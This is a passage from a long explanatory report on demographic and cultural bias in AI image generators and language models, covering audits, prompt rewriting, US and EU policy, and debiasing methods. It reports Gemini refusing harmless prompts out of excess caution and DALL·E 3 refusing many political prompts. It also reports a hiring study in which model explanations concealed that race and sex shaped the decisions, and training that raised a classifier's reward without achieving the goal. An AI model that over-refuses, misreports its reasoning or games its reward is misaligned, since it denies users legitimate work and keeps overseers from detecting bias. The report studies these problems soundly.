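| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The average across the two models is 61.5% women, which looks like a mild imbalance but describes neither model. GPT Image 1.5 also responded very differently to phrases most people would treat as interchangeable. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it drew mostly women for "someone" and almost none for "a human being".

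The software classed 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT's. The average apparent age was 26.5 in Gemini's images and 31.7 in GPT's.

Balestrio measured skin colour separately. Nearly 90% of the people GPT drew had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-point scale, while the people Gemini drew varied more and were darker on average. Some of that difference may come from make-up and lighting. Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, which made their skin measure as darker and redder. The analysis corrected for the colour of the light but could not remove the effect of the blush.

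### Warm people and competent people

For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel asked DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1 for colour portraits of "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person" in March and April 2025. Each model drew 64 images per prompt. The table gives the share of women.

| Model | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
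|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| All three | 73.4% | 71.4% | 23.4% |

The column for "person" shows that "warm" changed almost nothing and that "competent" accounted for nearly all of the difference between the warm and competent portraits. The researchers had expected "warm" to raise the share of women, but two of the models already drew women more than 80% of the time without the adjective. An article from bidt compares only the warm and competent portraits, which makes it look as if each adjective favoured one sex.

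Women made up 42.2% of Midjourney's portraits for "competent person", which is not significantly different from an even split but is half their share for "person". Whether this shows a bias about competence depends on whether the baseline is 50% or the model's own portraits for the neutral prompt.

Stable Diffusion XL drew women in 87.5% of these neutral portraits but men in 81% of the occupational images in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The sex a generator draws by default evidently depends on the prompt.

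### Skin tone and a family's income

Maurya and colleagues tested whether mentioning family income in a prompt changes the skin tone of the people generated. For each of 210 occupations, they requested an identity-card portrait of someone "from a high income family" and another of someone "from a low income family", then repeated both requests with extra instructions such as a plain background and no make-up. Three generators produced 2,515 usable images, and GPT-5 mini rated the skin tones on the Monk scale.

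| Model | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

Among people in high-income families, 96.4% had one of the five lighter skin tones, compared with 69.4% in low-income families. Gemini gave nobody from a high-income family one of the five darker tones. Both groups had the same occupations, so jobs don't explain the difference. The gap looked slightly smaller with the extra instructions, but the change could be due to chance.

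The experiment had no prompt that left out income, so it can't show whether "high income" lightened the skin or "low income" darkened it. GPT-5 mini also rated skin tone from the whole portrait, including any clothes that suggested wealth or poverty. If it associates poverty with darker skin, its ratings would exaggerate the difference in skin tone between the two groups.

### Baltimore, Chen and Charles

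Mucher and colleagues used places and surnames as well as jobs, because US census data give the racial make-up of all three. They wrote 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. They published the work in November 2026 but chose fast, cheap models already on the market in 2025: Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

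All three models drew Black people less often than their share in the census. Imagen 4 Fast drew only 172 people classed as Black in 15,000 images, and fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. The models did well with surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. They did worse with Charles, a surname that many Black Americans have but that isn't tied to one country.

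Stable Diffusion had the largest average distance from the census, 0.452, compared with about 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen. Part of this came from drawing a higher share of Asian people than in the US population, which would count against it less under a worldwide baseline. It also drew the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the people classed as Black averaged 31.5 in its images, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's. A buyer who compared only the racial shares would rank Stable Diffusion last and miss that the other two drew Black people with much lighter skin.

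In all three models, the people classed as Black also looked more alike than those in any other group. The software that measured this may be worse at telling dark-skinned faces apart, which would exaggerate the result.

### Changing the language of the prompt

The same request can produce a different mix of men and women in another language. Friedrich and colleagues compared nine languages in a 2025 study and found that both the direction and the strength of the gender bias depended on the language, according to TUM's summary, *Strength of gender biases in AI images varies across languages* (2025).

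The prompts took four forms. A German prompt for a doctor, for example, can use the masculine noun that traditionally covers both sexes, a neutral description ("a person working as a doctor"), a feminine noun, or a noun with an asterisk to show that it includes everyone. The masculine nouns gave the most skewed results, as Rinner (2025) reports in a fuller account. The neutral and asterisk forms reduced the skew only slightly, and neutral wording also made the images match the prompts less well.

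Some of this skew could be a misunderstanding of the request, because a model that draws a man for a masculine noun may be taking the word literally. Grammatical gender can't be the whole explanation, because bias rose substantially when the researchers switched from French to Spanish, which both have masculine and feminine job titles. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, also found too many men in science and technology jobs when they prompted DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1 in English, which has few masculine job titles. German prompts that named both sexes reduced the excess but did not remove it.

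### Laundry, lawns and computer games

Most audits cover occupations, where the skew may be unusually large. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 jobs. Five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families generated 200 images for each, or 3.2 million in all. The researchers kept the 2.29 million images in which everyone with an identifiable sex had the same one. These are some of the average results for activities:

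| Activity | Women |
|---|---|
| Looking after a baby | 88% |
| Crafts such as crocheting | 85% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Job interviews | 41% |
| Ordinary paid work | 34% |
| Making money or worrying about it | 24% |
| Computer games | 9% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |

Prompts about places produced a larger share of men than prompts about activities. Women appeared in about 68% of the images set in schools and 7% of those set in places connected with cars. Prompts about objects gave more balanced results, with women making up around 40% for most objects, though images with jewellery leaned towards women and those with metal objects towards men. Most jobs produced almost only men, so audits limited to occupations probably overstate how skewed everyday images are.

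Girrbach and colleagues could measure amplification only for jobs, because there are no workforce statistics for activities such as doing the laundry. Studies of housework find that women do more of the cleaning and men more of the mowing. Images that show computer gamers as male are harder to defend, since other research finds that gamers are less predominantly male than the stereotype suggests.

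The filter may also affect the results. The study removed images such as one of a man and a woman cooking together, which would show housework as fairly equal. This makes the split between the sexes easier to measure, but it ignores how often the models drew men and women side by side.

### Smiles, tilted heads and attractive faces

Weinmann and colleagues also found that when they asked the models for "a man" and "a woman", the face filled on average 13% of the image for men and 10% for women. Earlier research has linked larger faces in pictures to looking competent. Women also tilted their heads more (7.7 degrees, compared with 5.6 for men) and smiled more broadly. The differences varied by model, and Midjourney drew hardly anyone smiling.

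*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest generators. Its 27 systems were released from 2022 to 2026 and include GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney 8. Most of the prompts named a sex, a job and one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups, so the results concern how the systems portray people, not whom they draw by default. None of the prompts mentioned beauty.

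In a sample of the images, 550 US adults rated faces on a scale of 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and the average for each of the 23 generators with enough rated images was 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

People's ratings showed little or no narrowing of the gap, although three automatic measures, trained on ratings or labels of real photographs, suggested that it was closing. On the automatic measures, OpenAI's lead over photographs fell from 1.15 standard deviations with GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 with GPT Image 2. In people's ratings, it fell only from 2.06 points to 1.81. Midjourney's lead on the automatic measures fell between versions 6 and 8, while its lead in people's ratings rose.

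On the two main automatic measures, every generator's white faces scored higher than its Black ones. The software also gave white people higher scores in real photographs, by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations, so it is somewhat biased towards white faces. The gaps in the generated images were larger, at 0.61 and 0.74, so the generators added to the difference. The size of the racial gap is uncertain for the newer models because the software misjudged them.

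### Do biased images change what viewers think?

Experiments show that such images can affect people's judgements, at least briefly. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four studies in which participants saw six images and then answered a question that measured bias. Some saw images from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw images from a version that the researchers had made more inclusive. In one study, all six images showed Middle Eastern men. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images.

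Compared with those people, participants who saw the inclusive images gave less biased answers to all four questions, and those who saw the ordinary images gave more biased answers to three. Whether the researchers credited the images to AI or to an artist made no significant difference, so a label alone may not protect viewers. Preliminary research described by bidt suggests that people see AI systems as fairer than human creators, which could make them less likely to look for bias.

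Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing AI-generated faces changes how people judge job candidates with real photographs. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer-service job. Some profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group, while 12 others had the same real photographs for everyone. Participants who saw the AI faces would have interviewed 72.5% of those 12 candidates, compared with 77.4% for those who saw only ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

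The researchers picked AI faces that people found very attractive (rated 5.75 on average, against 2.99 for the real ones), so typical generated images may have a weaker effect. The AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and in the groups they showed, so the experiment doesn't prove that attractiveness was the cause. The statistical evidence for the difference in interviews is modest, and the study covered only one job and one session.

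The images a generator offers can also influence which one a user chooses to publish. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, examined 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and then ran five experiments with 2,994 US adults. The more stereotyped images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. Making people aware of the stereotypes led some to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. A picture of a male surgeon may well seem harmless to someone choosing it for one article, even if thousands of other users make the same choice.

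## What happens when developers change who appears in generated images?

Developers can change whom an image generator draws by altering its training or by editing the user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that a change to DALL·E 2 had made the people in its pictures more varied. Google tried to do the same with Gemini, but Gemini also varied the people in historical scenes where this made no sense. A 2026 study found that edited prompts add clichés about many countries.

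### How prompt rewriting works

Suppose a user types "an engineer inspecting a bridge". The product first gives these words to a language model, along with standing instructions that the user can't see. The instructions might tell the language model to describe the setting, and to pick a sex and an ethnicity if the user has named none. The language model then returns something like this:

"A South Asian woman in her forties, wearing a hard hat and an orange vest, inspects the cables of a suspension bridge on a cloudy morning."

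The image model receives only the longer text. The next person who types the same request may get a white man in his sixties.

The effect on a generator's output depends on how often the step adds a sex:

share of women = *r* · *t* + (1 − *r*) · *m*

Here *r* is the share of prompts to which the step adds a sex, *t* is the share of women among those additions, and *m* is the share of women the image model draws on its own. If *m* is 10%, and the step adds a sex to 80% of prompts and chooses women half the time, the share of women in the images is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. This assumes the image model always draws what the text specifies. The step doesn't change the model, so a customer who uses the model without it still gets 10% women.

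Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of real prompt rewrites for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. In January 2025, DALL·E 3 rewrote "a family" as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Few families look like this, and the same variety spread over many pictures would have been more believable. In March 2026, Google's Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach, and described their clothes and hair but not their ethnicity. Rewriting can also narrow a request, since "a couple" could have meant two men.

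Users usually can't turn off prompt rewriting, and the companies' websites don't show the rewritten prompt. Some companies return it to programmers who use their APIs, but xAI stopped doing so around March 2026. Outside auditors of xAI's system now see only the image, so they can't tell whether a skew came from the rewriting or from the image generation.

### DALL·E 2 in 2022

OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL·E 2 applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change worked "at the system level". OpenAI did not explain the technique, but the phrase suggests a step outside the image model, such as prompt rewriting.

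The developers aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which differs from that of the workforce in a particular job. About half the world's people are women, but far fewer than half of firefighters are.

After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that figure compares two percentages, at most about 8% of users said so before, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. So the change was easy to notice. But the result doesn't show how closely the images matched the world's population, since a user might call a set of images diverse because of one or two people in it.

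### Gemini in February 2024

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users soon complained about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people.

Google suspended the feature. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained what it had intended in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, while someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

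Raghavan said Google's tuning made no exception for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

A simple rule can produce the first fault, such as one that adds an ethnicity to any prompt that mentions a person without specifying one. This rule would leave "a white veterinarian" unchanged but alter "a German soldier in 1943", which names no ethnicity even though the setting largely determines it. A better rule has to account for what a prompt implies as well as what it states. Raghavan did not say whether Google had rewritten prompts, changed the model's training or done both.

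Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it, and turned it back on later that year. A more recent Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, showed the opposite problem in the January 2026 test, drawing almost only white-looking people for prompts such as "a person".

### A study of 8,960 prompts

Urman and colleagues studied how prompt rewriting affects generated images of different countries. They wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, politics and religion. They sent each one in English without naming a place, then again for each of 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The pairings covered 15 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Each system received 8,960 prompts in total.

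The three systems were DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. These examples come from a set that the researchers picked at random, with the prompts translated into English:

| System | Prompt | Details in the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | An opposition politician in Australia | The Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| DALL·E 3 | A person doing sports in Egypt | The Nile and the pyramids |
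| GPT Image 1.5 | A lawyer in Finland | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| Imagen 4 | A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Embroidered silk, gold jewellery and ornate tilework |

The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten prompt. A program turned each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the version for a place with the version for no place:

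markedness = 1 − cosine similarity

The score is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Prompts about Finland in Finnish scored highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African settings scored nearly as high.

Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the United States as the default and mark non-Western and non-English-speaking settings more heavily. Finland's score shows that the divide is not simply between the West and the rest of the world. Language may also explain part of the divide, because the American and British prompts, like those that named no place, were in English. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a street in Cairo should look different from a street in an unspecified country.

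The second measure was meant to detect a few stock details in pictures of unrelated subjects:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a place. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest, at up to 0.55. Their prevalence was only 15 to 22%, but their spread was 77 to 96%. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared whatever the subject of the prompt.

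This ranking depends on how the researchers combined the two numbers. They write that flattening is indicated only when prevalence and spread are both high, but they used an ordinary average, which can be high when only one of them is. A place with 18% prevalence and 90% spread scores 0.54, while one with 40% and 50% scores 0.45. A geometric mean, which penalises the imbalance, would reverse the order, with scores of 0.40 and 0.45. The study is therefore good evidence that the systems repeat a few details about Switzerland and Finland, but weak evidence that they flatten those countries the most.

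The researchers then read the most distinctive words for each place. These included pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia. DALL·E 3's list for the United States was also clichéd, with eagles, picket fences and baseball. The researchers themselves judged which words were stereotypes, without asking people in each country.

DALL·E 3's lists also named ethnic groups, such as Han, Uighur, Hui and Zhuang for China, and Fulani and Bantu for Cameroon. The two newer systems' lists for those countries named no such groups. As with the picnic, the reason could be an instruction in DALL·E 3 to vary people's ethnicity, though the study did not test for one.

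The scores exclude refused prompts, because a refusal returns no rewritten text. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those written in Russian about Russia, compared with less than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused no prompts. GPT Image 1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts on any subject, and its refusals were spread more evenly.

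### Finding the step that adds the clichés

On average, 33 to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of a system's pictures were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts. This doesn't prove that rewriting put those details in the pictures, because the image model might have added them anyway, such as a kangaroo in a picture of Australia.

To find the cause, Urman and colleagues used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions, and kept all other settings the same. If kangaroos appear with both versions, the image model is a source of them. If they appear only with the rewritten version, the rewriting is responsible, because the image model's own biases are the same in both conditions.

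This experiment covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. Another model described each picture, and the researchers compared each original's description with the rewritten version's. They used McNemar's test. Suppose "kangaroo" appears in both descriptions for 10 prompts, only in the rewritten version's for 40 and only in the original's for 5. The test excludes the 10 and checks whether a split of 40 to 5 is more uneven than chance would produce.

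For each model, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with the rewritten prompts, and only one or two became less common. The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. The words that became distinctive only after rewriting included "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia and "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added other details, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

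The researchers also used prompts about Switzerland to separate the effects of language and rewriting. They compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", then compared those English prompts with their rewritten versions. Rewriting changed the pictures substantially even when the language stayed the same, and it added fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

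These tests show that the rewritten wording causes two open models to produce clichés. They don't show how much of the stereotyping in OpenAI's pictures comes from rewriting, because the researchers did not run OpenAI's image model on the original prompts. The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, for the rewriting, so ordinary users may get different results. Still, a developer who changes only the image model won't remove clichés that the rewritten prompt explicitly requests, such as a koala.

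### Should developers intervene?

People who favour intervention can point out that leaving the output alone isn't neutral. Someone who types "a nurse" hasn't specified the nurse's sex, but the image model has to draw someone. The result depends on earlier decisions about data, filters and guidance, and it can be extreme, as with the 3,000 nurses who were all women. Experiments suggest that such pictures affect viewers' judgements, at least briefly. Raghavan adds the commercial argument that a product with users all over the world should work well for all of them.

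Opponents can reply that a company has no right to change a request secretly, because users who don't know about the added words can't object to them or remove them. There is also no agreed target. In Richter and colleagues' survey, only 5% of Americans wanted equal numbers of men and women. If a few companies choose the same target, they influence how very many people picture the world. The Gemini case shows that a well-meant rule can falsify history, and Urman and colleagues' results show that rewriting requests can add new stereotypes.

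Google and its critics both want image generators to depict historical scenes accurately and follow explicit requests. They disagree about prompts that don't specify who should appear. Accuracy can't settle that disagreement, because a picture of an unnamed firefighter doesn't depict a real person. The objection to rewriting prompts without telling users is harder to answer. A company could meet most of it by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it, but it would still have to choose a default for users who never look at the prompt.

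### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump sided with the opponents in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He complained that one model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and that another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced images celebrating those of other races. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity, equity and inclusion.

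The order covers only large language models that federal agencies buy, although two of its three examples concern pictures. Those models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which partly addresses the objection to secrecy.

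In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. When agencies buy image generators, they must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

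The order remains in force in December 2026, but agencies apply it differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, introduced a contract clause on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped a draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, though the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

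### The EU's duty to examine data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against any they find. A general-purpose image generator usually isn't classed as high-risk, though software that screens job applicants is. The article covers data and sets no rules for who should appear in a picture.

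The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for hiring and other listed uses on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the duty only if their design later changes significantly.

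The same regulation made voluntary checks easier. Developers of any AI system, including image generators, may now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct serious biases. They may do so only when other data, such as synthetic data, won't work, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. For example, a developer could check whether a data filter removes more pictures of one ethnic group than of another. The regulation justifies this use of sensitive data by calling bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest".

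A company can comply with both the American and the European rules, because the order doesn't forbid developers from examining their data and the AI Act doesn't require varied pictures. But Vought's guidance suggests that agencies may ask vendors what they changed to comply with other governments' regulations. A company that corrects a bias to comply with EU law may therefore have to explain the correction to an American agency.

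## Which remedies reduce bias, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training data, training the model further, editing its internal calculations or giving it instructions, but no remedy has worked on every test. Further training and internal edits have produced some of the largest reductions, but both require access to the model's weights. Instructions require almost no resources and anyone can write them, but their effects are unreliable.

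### Balancing the training data

Rebalancing means adding, removing or reweighting examples until groups appear in the proportions a developer wants. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) tests this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers averaged the difference between the probabilities CLIP gave to "man" and "woman" across 8,000 random photographs. A model that favors neither word would score about zero. Balancing the data brought the average closer to zero, but using a larger dataset did not.

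The data CLIP learned from last had a large effect, even if it made up only a tenth of the training. A developer can therefore fine-tune an existing model on balanced data instead of training a new one. But the finding also suggests that later training on unbalanced data could undo the improvement.

Balanced training data may not balance the output of models that, unlike CLIP, generate images. *Position* (2026), an essay on how training shapes models, lists this as an open problem. No study has established what share of the training pictures should show women if a developer wants women to appear in an occupation as often as they do in US labour statistics. The essay cites a 2022 finding that bias amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise the group more easily than the category it is learning. For example, it is easier to see that a picture shows a woman than that she is a paralegal.

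Guidance can also unbalance the output when the training pictures for a prompt are balanced. Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women, so women were about 45% of those with a clear label. If a developer balanced only the pictures captioned "lawyer", women would be more common among lawyers than in the pictures overall. In the simplified model of guidance used earlier, a strength of 1 would then produce about 55% women and a strength of 3 about 63%, even if the image model had learned the balanced data perfectly.

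Changing a filter is a narrower remedy. OpenAI's reweighting largely corrected the imbalance its filters introduced, but it required a new training run. Relaxing a filter, as OpenAI later did for DALL·E 3, readmits some of the material it was meant to remove.

### Training on matched pairs

Developers can also train on pairs of examples that differ only in a sign of group membership or a stereotype, so that the model learns to treat both versions alike. Kondapally and colleagues did this with tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared two tweets.

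Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested BiasEdit, a method that adjusts a small part of a model's weights until the model gives a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equal probability. The sentences come from the StereoSet benchmark, where continuations of "My neighbor is Hispanic" include "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50 is ideal.

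Across ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, the best result of four methods. That figure probably overstates its success, because the researchers counted any fall as a success, including one that took the score further below 50, and BiasEdit had been trained on examples from the benchmark they used for testing. Its effects also varied more than those of the other methods. In one run, stereotypes on an untargeted subject fell, but the model also became more than 20% worse at telling a sensible continuation from an irrelevant one.

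### Fine-tuning an image model towards chosen shares

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw demographic groups in proportions that a developer specifies. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the apparent sex or race of each person. The method then finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target proportions. If 20 of 24 pictures look male and the target is half women, it picks the eight that the classifier already rates closest to female. Training pushes those pictures towards the new label, while other penalties keep every picture similar to the original and every face realistic.

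The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured sex bias as the gap between the shares of men and women in 60 pictures per occupation, averaged over the occupations. The gap fell from 67 points to 23 when they corrected only sex, and to 16 when they corrected sex and race together. With so few pictures per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would score about 10 points by chance.

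The improvement carried over only partly to more varied captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". On 40 such captions, the jointly corrected model still had a sex gap of 32 points. Its race bias, the average gap between pairs of four racial groups, fell from 39 to 30 points, compared with 42 to 9 on the simpler prompts.

Correcting one trait could also leave another unchanged or make it worse. When the researchers corrected only race, the sex gap grew slightly, to 74 points. When they corrected sex and race, the share of people who looked old fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. They then added a target of 25% old people and reached 24.8% overall without losing the other improvements, though results still varied by occupation.

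Correcting sex bias took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors, then high-end AI chips. In a small set of pictures, the lead author found that some faces had unnatural skin, some cartoons became noisier, and the model seemed to draw the rapper Snoop Dogg less accurately. Changing the network that draws the image also produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one sex but the lead author saw as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the text encoder instead.

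*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that methods that need training data or model weights are hard to apply to closed models. Changing the sampling settings, where users can do so, is less demanding, and Roos and colleagues suggest combining it with other remedies.

### Asking speakers of the dialect

Annotators who dislike a dialect can pass that dislike on to a reward model, so one remedy is to involve people who speak it.

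Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, show what can go wrong when software stands in for those speakers. They trained three small models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, first on about 20 million tokens of text in 18 varieties of English, then on answers that a program had converted into the target dialect. They then compared three preference-training methods. DPO used pairs in which the dialect version was treated as better than the standard one. GRPO and GSPO used a reward weighted 80% toward dialect features detected by a classifier and 20% toward keeping the meaning.

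GRPO scored highest for dialect features. But when six native or near-native speakers, two per variety, compared answers from one of the models, they judged GRPO's the least dialectal. In a three-way choice, they preferred DPO for Indian and Northern British English, giving it about half of the votes. For Australian English, GSPO won with 36%, barely above chance. In a separate linguistic analysis, GRPO's text had the fewest visible dialect markers for two of the three models. Training with GRPO had evidently raised the classifier's score without producing recognisable dialect.

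The training could also damage other abilities. In versions trained on all the varieties together, Qwen3-8B's score on a reasoning test fell from 70.0% to 55.9% after the first stage, then rose to 74.2% after DPO. Llama 3.1 8B started at 46.5% and ended at 30.7% after GRPO.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers, including linguists, decide which features of nine national varieties of English people use and which a model should use in its replies. The two lists differed greatly. For some varieties, the speakers rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database as unsuitable for a model. All of them rejected the filler word "like", although they agreed that people use it often. When other native speakers compared replies in six of the varieties, they preferred replies that followed the list for models in about 81% of cases and replies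 that imitated users in about 4%.

Fine-tuning on the resulting conversations raised accuracy on the researchers' own single-exchange tests from about 30% to 90%. The gain was much smaller on real text from an outside collection, where the same kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at identifying the variety from 38.9% to 58.3%. The work does not cover AAE, and a model's ability to recognise a variety does not guarantee that it serves the variety's speakers well.

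Neither project trained a reward model on speakers' own ratings, which would test this remedy most directly. For AAE, the best comparison so far is *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which found that steering, an internal edit, changed a model's choice of dialect more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

### Removing race and sex from a model's calculations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether telling a model not to discriminate works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked eight models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

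The instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some versions the office locations. When the prompt described Meta, Mistral Small's race gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

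The gaps were about as large after the researchers edited Meta's description to remove phrases about people "from all backgrounds", which might have contributed to them. The gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

When the commercial models were made to explain their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or sex. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". Both explanations listed the format and the lack of private-sector experience as weaknesses, but only Baker's gave them as reasons for rejection. A manager who read only one explanation would have no reason to suspect bias.

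The researchers then edited the models' activations. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find a direction that distinguishes Black from White people and another that distinguishes women from men. For each direction *u*, they calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. At every layer and token, they replaced the activations *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) · *u*

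where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. If the averages for White and Black applicants are 2 and 4, the edit moves everyone to 3. Steering towards AAE pushes a model in a chosen direction, while this edit gives both groups the same position.

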